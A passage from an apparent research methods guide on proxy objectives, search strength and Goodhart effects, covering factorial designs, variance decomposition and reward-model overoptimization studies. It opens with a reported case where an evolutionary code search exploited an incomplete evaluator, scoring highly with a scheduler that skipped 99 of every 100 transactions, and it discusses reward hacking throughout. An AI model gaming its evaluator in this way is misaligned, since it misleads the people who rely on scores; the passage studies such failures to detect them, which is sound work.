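| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 4,229 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 4,766 | 21,277 |

The score of 21,277 for transaction scheduling comes from a program that schedules one transaction out of every 100 and skips the rest. The evaluator never checked that a schedule was complete. Only two of AdaEvolve's forty starts found this exploit, so a study with three starts would have had about a 15% chance of finding it. The exploit probably also explains AdaEvolve's lead in the single-start column, which averages all forty starts. If both exploiting runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged roughly 3,900, and AdaEvolve would have been last without the exploit.

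In this experiment, extra starts raised the proxy score but produced a useless scheduler. Every run used the same incomplete evaluator, so the results cannot show how extra starts would have performed with a sound one.

### Checking that strength has changed

A comparison of search strengths should begin by fixing the base distribution, which means giving every run the same search space, starting candidate, prompt and treatment of invalid candidates. Random search from this base, run under each objective, then provides a reference for the other methods. A sample of 10,000 is reasonable for placing a solution at the level of one in 1,000, since about ten of its members should score that high.

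The experimenter should record every candidate in order, with its proxy score and the resources used to evaluate it, and measure the target afterwards. One long run then supplies the results for all shorter ones, provided that the algorithm's steps do not depend on the total budget. Simulated annealing gradually accepts fewer steps that worsen the proxy score, often on a schedule set by the total budget, in which case each budget needs a separate run.

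A comparison should report search strength on two scales, effort (such as the number of evaluations used) and result (such as the quantile of the proxy reached). For best-of-n, the divergence can replace the quantile if ties are rare.

Finally, the stronger setting must reach higher proxy scores. If the proxy is noisy, checking this requires scoring the selected solutions again to remove the optimiser's curse. Oved and colleagues did this for transaction scheduling, where each evaluation used a random workload.

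Some large increases in budget fail the check. On one of the datasets in the study by Rodrigues and colleagues, the advisor's best validation accuracy was 76.1% after both 12 and 40 evaluations. On the server-scheduling task, going from one start to forty raised EvoX's expected score from 26.254 to 26.256. A level target in these runs would not have shown that the proxy withstands strong optimisation, because the experiment had not varied search strength.

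## Varying the objective in a controlled way

Swapping one proxy for another usually changes several things at once. Suppose an engineer replaces a coarse simulation with a finer one and the search returns better designs. The finer simulation probably has smaller errors, but it also takes longer to run, so the search may have scored fewer candidates. The finer simulation may also have removed a single false peak that caused all the bad designs. To find out which of these mattered, the engineer would need to change one property of the proxy and keep the others fixed.

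### What can differ between two proxies

| Property | How to vary it alone | What often changes by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | Multiply one fixed set of errors by a constant | Correlation with the target, spread of the scores |
| Correlation with the target | Mix the target with noise and keep the total spread fixed | Size of the error |
| Shape of the error's tail | Draw errors from another distribution with the same variance | Size of a typical error |
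| Omitted terms | Set one term to its average for every candidate | Relative weight of the other terms, spread of the scores |
| Training data | Keep the model and sample size, change where the examples come from | Where the model is accurate, spread of the scores |
| Simulator resolution | Run the same solver on a coarser grid | Time per candidate, failed runs, smoothness |
| Metric | Apply another formula to the same stored outputs | Ties, noise, scale |

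The first two rows are hard to vary separately. If the error is independent of the target and its standard deviation is ε times the target's, the correlation between proxy and target is 1/√(1 + ε²), so changing the size of the error also changes the correlation. A distortion that isn't noise can separate them. For example, a proxy equal to three times the target has large errors but a correlation of exactly 1.

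Adding noise also widens the spread of the scores. The proxy p = ρq + √(1 − ρ²)e avoids this if the target q and the noise e are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. It then has correlation ρ with the target and the same spread for every ρ. Some studies of engineering design set a surrogate's accuracy in a similar way.

Many different proxies can have the same correlation with the true reward, so *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with it. The paper also cites a classification by Pan and colleagues that helps with the row on omitted terms. In that classification, a proxy can give the right terms the wrong weights, use a different quantity to stand for the same concept, or measure the right quantity over too narrow a range.

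Wrong weights can do as much damage as a missing term. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of an automated restaurant manager whose objective rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, serving more meals requires cheaper ingredients, which lower satisfaction. Every point on the frontier between the two aims is the optimum of some proxy that rewards both, including the point where satisfaction is sacrificed completely. Experimenters comparing omission with misweighting should therefore check which solutions are feasible, because that determines how much damage a wrong weight can do.

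Changing the training data tends to have the most side effects. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models, varying the share of training prompts whose answers came from the language model they would later train. Raising that share from 0% to 100% increased accuracy on that language model's answers from 58.7% to 66.0%, but it lowered accuracy on answers from other sources from 76.2% to 63.0% and doubled the variance of the reward model's scores.

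When comparing simulators, the main precaution is to fix the number of candidates as well as the computing time, because a search can score far more designs per hour on a coarse grid. When comparing metrics, the main precaution is to count ties, because accuracy on 100 validation examples can take only 101 values, while a score based on predicted probabilities can separate almost any two models.

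### Why the size of the error is not enough

A proxy that differs from the target only by a constant, however large, ranks candidates in the same order, so searching harder does no harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* accordingly defines misspecification as a failure to preserve the target's ordering of outputs.

Conversely, a proxy with small errors on average can fail badly under strong search, as proxy A does in the five-output example from Wahi. Weighting each output by how often it occurs gives these figures, on a scale from 0 to 1 for the errors:

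| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average absolute error | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.93 | −0.43 |

Proxy A would look accurate in validation on ordinary outputs, because its worst error falls on an output that makes up only 0.5% of draws and so hardly affects the averages. But a search through 1,024 draws almost always finds that output.

Cross and colleagues prove that a single error can be enough to make a proxy fail. If there are finitely many states of the world and none is perfect, a proxy can be right about every state except the worst, give that one a perfect score, and so make a sufficiently strong optimiser choose it. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. The proof shows only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training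 would produce one.

The error's range M, the difference between its largest and smallest values, is a better guide than its size. Wahi shows that a search can change the gap by at most M√(d/2), where d is the divergence from the starting distribution in nats. A constant offset has a range of zero, so its gap cannot grow. For other errors, the limit is useful only when the search is very gentle. It is 10% of M at 0.02 nats, but 84% at 1.40 nats, the divergence for best-of-ten.

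### Independent errors and their tails

The best-understood case is a proxy that equals the target plus an error independent of the target. In the mathematical model, search keeps only the candidates whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and the question is how their average target value changes as the threshold rises. This model describes random sampling well, but adaptive search less well.

Suppose two candidates have target values of 0 and 1, and both receive a proxy score of m. The first then has an error of m, and the second has an error of m − 1. The rarer the larger error is relative to the smaller one, the more strongly the score favours the better candidate. The table shows how many times more likely the better candidate is than the other to receive a given score, for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, exponential errors with a mean of 1, and power-law errors whose density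 falls as x⁻³·⁵.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | about 300 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

With normal errors, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that the candidate is better, so more search keeps helping until the target reaches its maximum, if it has one. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger. With power-law errors, the evidence weakens until a very high score gives almost no information about the target, because an error of 20 is almost as common as an error of 19.

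*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses several combinations of target and error. In two of them, the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only the shape of the error distribution differs. The next table applies the paper's formulas to errors with a standard deviation of 0.0135, which gives both proxies a correlation of 0.999 with the target.

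| Candidates kept | Average target, exponential error | Average target, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Top 1 in a million | 0.99 | 0.59 |

An experiment that kept the top 1% would have found no difference between these proxies. They have the same variance and correlation, and checking a few hundred ordinary candidates would probably not distinguish them either. Under the power law, the average target eventually returns to 0.50, which removes all the benefit of searching.

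When the target also follows a power law, an error with a heavier tail than the target's still makes strong search harmful, but the harm may appear only when the search is very large. In one example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, it begins at about 22 bits, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 4 million random candidates. An experiment with a budget of 10,000 candidates would have shown only improvement.

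*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions. Both of its theorems on thresholds assume that error and target are independent and that the target has a finite mean. For the gain to vanish, the error must be subexponential (roughly, a large sum of two errors usually comes from one huge error) and the target's tail must be sufficiently lighter than the error's. For the target to rise without limit, the error's tail must fall faster than any exponential and the target must have no upper bound.

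Limiting how far a policy can diverge from its starting point does not solve the problem of heavy tails. Suppose a policy raises the probability of proxy scores above a very high threshold t to c/t, for some fixed c. This adds about c to the average score, because each of these rare outputs scores at least t. With heavy tails, the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score, almost no divergence and no gain on the target, although training may not find them.

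If the proxy's error is independent of the target, selected candidates cannot be worse on average than random ones, no matter how heavy the error's tail is, because a candidate with a higher target value is at least as likely to pass any threshold on the proxy. So if a search ends with a target value below the random average, as it does under Wahi's proxy A, the error must depend on the target.

### When errors depend on the target

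The main objection to these results is that real errors are not random noise. A fixed scoring program makes the same error every time it scores the same candidate, and its errors are often related to what makes a candidate bad. For example, a molecule may get a misleadingly good docking score because of the same greasy surface that makes it useless as a drug.

Kwa and colleagues found indirect evidence for this objection. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and the distributions looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were also light-tailed and independent of the target, optimising such models should not reduce the target. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had reported that optimising other reward models did reduce it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the target, though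 they could not rule out heavier tails that their search had missed.

Dependence between the error and the target can make a proxy worse even when it makes the errors smaller. In an example adapted from the same paper, the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is independent and normal with a standard deviation of 2. Stronger search then raises the average target of the selected candidates without limit. Removing the error from every candidate whose target is below −1 or above 1 makes the proxy exactly right about the best and worst candidates, but only mediocre ones can then reach a high score by luck. At high thresholds, these make up nearly all of the selected candidates, and the average target never gets above 1.

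Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, target and error are jointly normal. If a is the variance of the target, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the average target above a high proxy threshold m is close to

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The target therefore rises with the threshold whenever a + c, the covariance between the target and the proxy, is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive. Without that assumption, an error that varies more than the target and is strongly negatively correlated with it can make a + c negative. Stronger search then lowers the target even though both tails are light.

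Their second case is a constructed example with a heavy-tailed error. The target is never negative, and very large errors occur almost only where it is close to zero. As the threshold m rises, the average target falls in proportion to 1/mᵇ⁻¹, where b is now the exponent of the error's power law. Doubling the threshold cuts the average target to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. A larger b means a lighter tail, so the target falls faster when the tail is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. With this kind of dependence between error and target, the tail alone does not predict which of two proxies is worse.

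A proxy can also fail when its error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such an error with a heavier tail for worse candidates, and under strong search the target falls without limit.

They also simulate a more realistic error in a recommendation system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. The proxy and the target use the same formula for satisfaction and differ only in the value they use for how easily the user's taste shifts. Over 100,000 random settings of the system, the two had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting reached 56,539. Because this error is a wrong assumption about the user rather than noise, an experimenter testing proxies of this kind should vary the assumption. Adding noise until the correlation fell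 to 0.8 would produce a quite different proxy.

### A limited description and a limited search

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information about a goal an optimiser needs. A designer describes part of the true reward function, and an agent that knows its environment optimises a proxy built from that description. The baseline is the best average result a policy can achieve with no information about the goal or the environment.

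Their first theorem concerns an agent that finds the exact maximum of the proxy. For such an agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold on average, the description must contain at least D/p bits. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimising an arbitrary reward, and p is the highest probability with which a well-informed agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over environments. If the threshold is 0.5, optimising the arbitrary reward yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the description needs at least 2.3 million bits.

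That figure depends on the strong assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes. A second version lets groups of outcomes share a reward, and the requirement then depends on how reliably the agent can reach a group.

The "Goldilocks" theorem covers an agent with limited capability that maximises λ times the proxy minus its divergence from the baseline policies. λ therefore sets the strength of the search. For any information limit above zero, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a better average result than the baseline. The only condition is that the baseline policies sometimes differ in true value.

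When λ is very small, the target changes by approximately λ times the covariance between proxy and target over the starting policies. A description with little information is therefore enough to help at first, as long as it makes this covariance even slightly positive. Under Wahi's proxy B the covariance is negative, so even a gentle search does harm. As λ grows, the result depends increasingly on the few policies with the highest proxy scores, and the starting covariance is little guide to how those policies perform on the target.

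This is a reason to assess the objective and the search together. A proxy that is accurate enough for a weak optimiser can be disastrous for a strong one, so no fixed level of accuracy makes a proxy safe at every strength. There is also no single strength that suits every proxy. In the theorem, the designer can choose the proxy and λ together, and there is no guarantee that there is a strength at which a given proxy helps; with proxy B, for example, the best choice is not to search at all.

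### When one objective is easier to search

Changing the objective can also change how fast the search makes progress, which is the main confound in comparisons of proxies. Razin and colleagues studied this effect in policy-gradient training, which shifts a language model's probabilities towards answers that score above its current average. If all the likely answers to a prompt have nearly the same score, training is slow, even if the scores rank them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given gain is at least proportional to the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large.

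They tested this on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model as the target. Besides the five proxies, they trained on the target itself and on a copy of it that kept the ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale, but the variance among answers to the same prompt still differed from one reward to another.

| Objective | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
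|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Proxy trained only on other answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| Target | 0.26 | 100% |
| Compressed copy of the target | 0.11 | 100% |

The compressed copy raised the target much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the target more than training on the target itself. After one pass, the gain on the target correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers, though these correlations come from only a handful of objectives. With longer training, the target levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Researchers who stopped after one pass could therefore have mistaken the faster early gains from inaccurate objectives for evidence that those objectives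 are better.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it would select the same answer from every sample under the target and its compressed copy. CMA-ES also works from ranks, but stretching or compressing the scores can change which point Bayesian optimisation evaluates next.

Some proxy errors even speed up training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that policy-gradient training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around a mediocre answer if that answer is common at the start and the best one is rare. A proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this delay and can raise the target faster than training on the target itself. They also show that errors on answers the model almost never gives have a negligible effect on training of limited length. Best-of-n with thousands of draws may find those answers, so errors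 that are harmless in such training can ruin its results.

The experimenter can detect the confound by comparing the proxy quantiles that the searches reach. If, after 200 evaluations, one search has reached the top 1 in 1,000 on its own proxy and the other only the top 1 in 50 on its own, the searches differ in strength as well as in objective.

Another check is to add a copy of one proxy that ranks candidates identically but spreads their scores differently, as Razin and colleagues did with the target. Because the rankings match, any consistent difference in results between the original and the copy comes from how easy each is to search. A third check is to draw one pool of candidates and apply best-of-n to it under every objective. Apart from ties, this gives each objective the same search strength, but the pool will lack the unusual candidates that only an adaptive search would reach.

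If one objective is harder to search because of the spread of its scores, the experimenter can standardise the scores among candidates that the search is likely to propose, or replace each score with its percentile. Standardising over a broader collection may not be enough, as Razin's experiment with a common scale showed. If the objective is harder to search for another reason, such as large flat regions, the experimenter can run its search for longer, until both searches reach the same percentile on their own proxies.

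A team with a fixed evaluation budget may not want this correction. If it can run only 200 evaluations, an objective that is easy to search has an advantage, and the uncorrected comparison shows which objective to use. The corrected comparison is for judging whether the proxy's errors caused the failure.

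## Running a factorial experiment and reading its result

An experimenter has to vary both the proxy and the search strength in the same experiment to find out how much each contributes to a failure. A factorial design runs every chosen objective at every chosen search strength, so three of each make nine combinations, or cells. Varying one factor at a time would take only five cells, but it would not show the interaction, which is how much the effect of search strength depends on the objective.

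### Choosing levels and repeating runs

The levels should cover choices that somebody might make. If a team could run anywhere from 100 to 10,000 evaluations, those are natural end points for the budget. *How do you select and scale the process variables?*, from the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, advises experimenters to be "bold, but not foolish", because extreme settings can make runs fail or make the process behave erratically. It also recommends adding a middle setting, which can reveal a bend that two end points would miss, and warns against recording only a combined measure, such as a ratio. For proxies, this means storing the proxy score and the target score as well as the gap.

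Each cell needs to be run on several problem instances, with several seeds on each. A problem instance is one task, such as one protein to design for or one dataset to tune on. A seed fixes the random choices within one run. Using more seeds makes the estimate for one instance more precise, but testing whether the result carries over to other problems requires more instances.

Suppose the true difference between two cells varies across instances with a standard deviation of 0.5, and repeated runs on one instance vary with a standard deviation of 1. With K instances and R independent runs per cell on each, the standard error of the average difference is √(0.25/K + 2/(KR)). For the same total number of runs, using 50 instances with five runs per cell on each, instead of five instances with 50, reduces the standard error from 0.24 to 0.11.

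With best-of-n, one pool of candidates can serve every proxy and every budget. For twenty instances and ten seeds, a nine-cell experiment then needs 200 pools instead of 1,800 separate runs. A lucky pool tends to help in every cell, so much of the luck cancels out when cells are compared. However, results from one pool are correlated, as are the successive steps of a single run, which *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) describes as a series of typically highly correlated random variables. The analysis has to allow for this correlation, so every result needs a label for its instance and seed. *DECoVaC* (2019) also runs the same seed more than once and labels each rerun, which separates the effect of the seed from variation that remains when the seed is fixed.

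The experimenter should choose the outcome, its scale, the treatment of failed runs and the statistical model before seeing any results. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that an experiment may have one plausible main effect and many possible interactions, so a researcher who is free to try them all is more likely to report a false one. Predicting a curve in advance is a harder test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose a formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, then checked it by running the search up to n = 60,000.

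### A model for the results

A suitable model for the outcome y with objective i, search strength j, instance k and seed r is

yᵢⱼₖᵣ = μ + Oᵢ + Sⱼ + Iᵢⱼ + Pₖ + Rₖᵣ + εᵢⱼₖᵣ

μ is the overall average, Oᵢ and Sⱼ are the main effects of the objective and the search, and Iᵢⱼ is their interaction. Pₖ and Rₖᵣ are the effects of the instance and of the seed used on it, and ε is the remaining noise.

Instance and seed are random effects, so the model treats them as draws from a distribution and estimates its spread. If the instances represent the problems people will face later, the spread of Pₖ shows how much results are likely to vary between problems, according to *Statistical Models for the Analysis of Optimization Algorithms with Benchmark Functions* (2020).

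As written, the model has each instance shift every cell by the same amount. A hard instance may also make one proxy much worse than another, so the effects of objective and search should normally be allowed to vary by instance. Otherwise the analysis will overstate the evidence from fifty seeds on five instances.

To test for an interaction, the experimenter fits the model with and without the interaction term Iᵢⱼ and compares twice the difference in log-likelihood with a chi-squared distribution, which has four degrees of freedom in a three-by-three design. Geburek, Mallik and colleagues (2024) apply such models to hyperparameter tuning in *LMEMs for post-hoc analysis of HPO Benchmarking*. They warn that the formulas are easy to misuse and suggest a simple analysis of variance when in doubt.

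### Splitting the variance

An analysis of variance starts from the average outcome in each cell of a table with objectives as rows and search strengths as columns. The effect of an objective or a search strength is its row or column average minus the grand average. Adding both effects to the grand average gives a prediction for each cell. The interaction is the cell's actual average minus that prediction.

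Averaging the squared effects of each kind over all the cells gives three numbers. They add up exactly to the variance between cells, because each factor's effects sum to zero over its levels and the interactions sum to zero along every row and column. Dividing each number by the total gives its share of the variance. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes how researchers use the same decomposition to rank hyperparameters by importance.

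### A worked example

Let the target q of a random candidate follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is p = q + z, where the error z is independent of q and normal with mean zero and standard deviation s. The search is best-of-n.

The proxy's variance is 1 + s², so the highest proxy score among n candidates averages √(1 + s²)·e(n), where e(n) is the average maximum of n standard normal draws. All n draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The maximum therefore has density nΦ(x)ⁿ⁻¹φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density, and averaging x over the maximum's density gives e(n). *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out this step in full. For 10, 100 and 1,000 draws, e(n) is 1.539, 2.508 and 3.241.

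The covariance between proxy and target is 1, so a candidate with proxy score p has an average target of p/(1 + s²). Applying this to the winner gives

expected target = e(n)/√(1 + s²)

and subtracting it from the expected proxy score gives

expected gap = s²·e(n)/√(1 + s²).

If all candidates were equally good, as in Smith and Winkler's example of the optimiser's curse, the gap for ten draws and s = 1 would be 1.54. Real differences in quality reduce it to 1.09, because a high score then partly reflects high quality.

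The next table gives the expected gap for three proxies, whose correlations with the target are 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45.

| Error s | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 4.49 | 5.80 | 4.35 |
| Average | 1.39 | 2.27 | 2.94 | 2.20 |

The bottom right cell shows the interaction. The worst proxy adds 2.14 to the grand average and the largest search adds 0.74, which gives a predicted gap of 5.08. The actual gap is 0.72 larger. Varying one factor at a time from the top left cell would have given a worse prediction. From that cell, the worst proxy adds 2.41 and the largest search adds 0.38, which gives a predicted gap of 3.13, little more than half the actual gap.

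Averaged over the nine cells, the squared effects are 2.53 for the objective, 0.40 for search and 0.21 for the interaction. The objective therefore accounts for about 81% of the variance, search for 13% and the interaction for 7%.

### The answer depends on the range

These percentages depend on which proxies the experimenter chose. The objective's share is six times the search's here because the proxies range from good to poor. If the experimenter had compared three similar ones, with s = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the same calculation would have attributed 84% to search.

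| Outcome | Values of s | Values of n | Objective | Search | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.5, 1, 2 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 81% | 13% | 7% |
| Gap | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 15% | 84% | 1% |
| Gap | 0.5, 1, 2 | 1, 10, 100 | 37% | 41% | 22% |
| Logarithm of gap | 0.5, 1, 2 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Target | 0.5, 1, 2 | 10, 100, 1,000 | 45% | 51% | 4% |

The third row returns to the original proxies and changes only the budgets, replacing 1,000 draws with a single draw. Search now has the larger effect, because a single draw involves no selection and has an average gap of zero. Whether search or the objective dominates therefore depends on choices such as including a no-search baseline, and the question can't be answered without stating the ranges of both proxies and budgets.

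Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) made this argument about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If two people each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick doesn't measure their relative contributions. An analysis of variance is "local" in Lewontin's sense because its result depends on which genotypes and environments are in the sample.

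Removing a source of variation can therefore increase the total variance. In the first design above, the variance between cells is 3.13. Fixing the search at 1,000 draws removes all variation due to search, but the variance among the three remaining cells is 4.50 because the proxies differ most when the search is strong.

*SigOpt Mulch* (2023) computed importance scores for 12 hyperparameters from 1,024 configurations on each of 28 tasks, and cautions that the scores depend on the search space, the task and the metric. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), each hyperparameter on its own looked unimportant over the whole space, because a few combinations of settings had very large errors. Restricting the analysis to the best configurations gave a better picture of the region a tuner cares about. A rare exploit could distort a comparison of proxies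 in the same way, because squaring the deviations gives a few extreme runs most of the weight.

A wider range does not solve the problem if the levels are a sample from a larger set. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* distinguishes the spread among the levels in the experiment from the spread among all the levels that could have been drawn. A company choosing between only three reward models needs the first kind of spread. If the three stand for all the reward models it could train, it needs the second, which is hard to estimate from so few. Even with no noise and normally distributed effects, a 95% confidence interval for that spread would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

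### The answer depends on the scale

The interaction in the worked example disappears when the outcome is the logarithm of the gap. The gap is a product of one term that depends only on s and another that depends only on n, and logarithms turn products into sums. Going from 10 to 1,000 draws adds 0.38 to the gap under the best proxy and 3.05 under the worst, but it multiplies both by 2.1. Both descriptions are correct. (The logarithm can't handle the design with a single draw, where the average gap is zero.)

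*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) raised this problem for psychology experiments that measure the probability of a response. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. Over 100 km, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Rohrer and Arslan simulated a mentoring programme that reduced the quit rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote employees and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site employees. The programme had a much larger effect on on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but a larger effect on remote staff as a relative reduction (76% against 30%). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible should care about the difference in percentage points. The choice of scale also matters in studies that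 report the share of runs in which a search exploits its proxy. If a poor proxy already fails in 95% of runs, extra search can add at most 5 points, so some interaction is almost inevitable.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves order. In Wahi's five-output example, going from two draws to eight raises the target under proxy A and lowers it under proxy B. Such a change of scale can alter the size of these effects but not their direction. For other interactions, the experimenter should say which scale suits the decision and, as Rohrer and Arslan recommend, show the results on any other scale that readers might reasonably prefer.

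### The answer depends on the outcome

With the target as the outcome, the original nine cells give these results:

| Error s | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 2.24 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 |

Search now accounts for 51% of the variance and the objective for 45%. The search effect has also changed direction. Stronger search widens the gap in every row but also raises the expected target, as it always does when errors are normal and independent of the target. Someone who measured only the gap would conclude that searching less is safer, but searching less would always produce worse solutions on average.

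The decline from peak on these average curves is zero in all nine cells, so there is no variance to divide. The drop that *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* measures would also be zero, because it requires the proxy and the true reward to move in opposite directions at some point as optimisation gets stronger. In a single run, a worse candidate can still replace a better one by luck. Averaging the declines of individual runs would therefore give a positive number even though the average target never falls, so the experimenter needs to specify whether to measure the decline of the average curve or average the declines of individual runs.

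*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same steady rise for normal errors, but the reward models in its experiments did not show it. The worked example therefore shows how to read an experiment, and its percentages are not estimates for any real proxy.

### A better summary: the exchange rate

Instead of variance shares, the result can be reported as an exchange rate, which is the amount of extra search that would produce the same gap as a given worsening of the proxy. *Discussion of "Analysis of variance"*, a published response to Gelman, gives a reason to prefer such a summary. People concerned with a specific set of treatments usually want to know the differences among them and rarely need the variance.

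In the normal model, replacing a proxy with error s by one with error s′ multiplies the gap by a factor

c = [s′²/√(1 + s′²)] / [s²/√(1 + s²)].

The equivalent amount of search is the n′ for which e(n′) = c·e(n). Going from s = 1 to s = 1.1 gives c = 1.151, so for ten draws e(n′) must be 1.771. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of 1.766 for 16 draws and 1.794 for 17, so the equivalent search is about 16 draws. For large n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives e(n) ≈ (0.2069·ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is easy to invert.

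| Starting draws n | Draws at s = 1 with the same gap as n draws at s = 1.1 | Draws at s = 1.1 with the same target as n draws at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 12 |
| 100 | 310 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 |

The same small worsening of the proxy has the same effect as adding 6 draws at the top of the table and about 5,000 at the bottom. The average maximum of n draws grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so multiplying it by c means raising n to a power of about c², and the number of draws needed rises quickly. Doubling the error from s = 1 to s = 2 widens the gap as much as going from 10 draws to about 12,000, or from 100 to about 5 billion.

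The last column is more useful to a team stuck with the worse proxy, because it shows how many extra draws make up for the lost target value. Here it takes 2 in the first row and about 800 in the last. Under a proxy whose target value peaks and then falls as search increases, extra search may never make up the loss.

An exchange rate does not depend on the spacing of the levels, or on whether the experimenter uses the gap or its logarithm, because two equal gaps stay equal on any scale. It does depend on the starting point. The compute-equivalent gain in AI training is closely analogous. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it as a function f(C), where a new algorithm needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one's performance at compute C. The value of f can vary with C. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a single multiplier for all scales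 as a misspecified model, since past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. Experiments on proxies should likewise report the exchange rate at several budgets.

With real data, the experimenter doesn't need a formula for e(n). They plot the outcome against the budget for each proxy, pick a point on one curve, and find the budget at which the other curve reaches the same outcome. Resampling the problem instances gives an interval for that budget. If the second curve never reaches the chosen outcome, the result is a bound, such as "more than 10,000 draws". If the curve rises and then falls, it may reach that outcome twice, and the experimenter should report both crossings. In Wahi's example, the expected target falls to 0.18 after two draws under proxy B, but only after somewhere between 64 and 1,024 draws under proxy A.

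### Common errors

Running only one seed per cell is the most damaging shortcut. In the worked example with s = 1, the gap in a single best-of-ten run has a standard deviation of about 0.8, while going from 10 to 100 draws widens the average gap by only 0.69. A comparison of one run at each setting would therefore show the larger gap at 10 draws about a quarter of the time. With one run on one instance per cell, the model also cannot separate an interaction from noise.

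Detecting an interaction takes more data than detecting a main effect. In a two-by-two design with independent runs, the interaction, measured as a difference between two differences, has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, detecting it equally reliably takes 16 times as many runs. Finding no significant interaction in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the factors act separately.

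Another error is to choose levels for convenience. A laboratory may have three saved reward models of nearly equal quality and a search budget that it can raise a hundredfold by running overnight. Most of the variation in its experiment will probably appear to come from search. Doubling both factors is no fairer, because they are measured in unrelated units. Starting from an error of s = 1 and 100 draws, doubling the draws widens the gap by 10%, while doubling the error widens it by 153%.

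Finally, researchers sometimes interpret main effects even when a strong interaction makes them meaningless. Going from two to eight draws raises the target by 0.20 under Wahi's proxy A and lowers it by 0.18 under proxy B. The amount of search matters a great deal under both proxies, but its main effect is only +0.01 because the two changes nearly cancel when averaged. The experimenter should report the effect of search separately for each proxy.

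## Comparing solutions matched on score or quality

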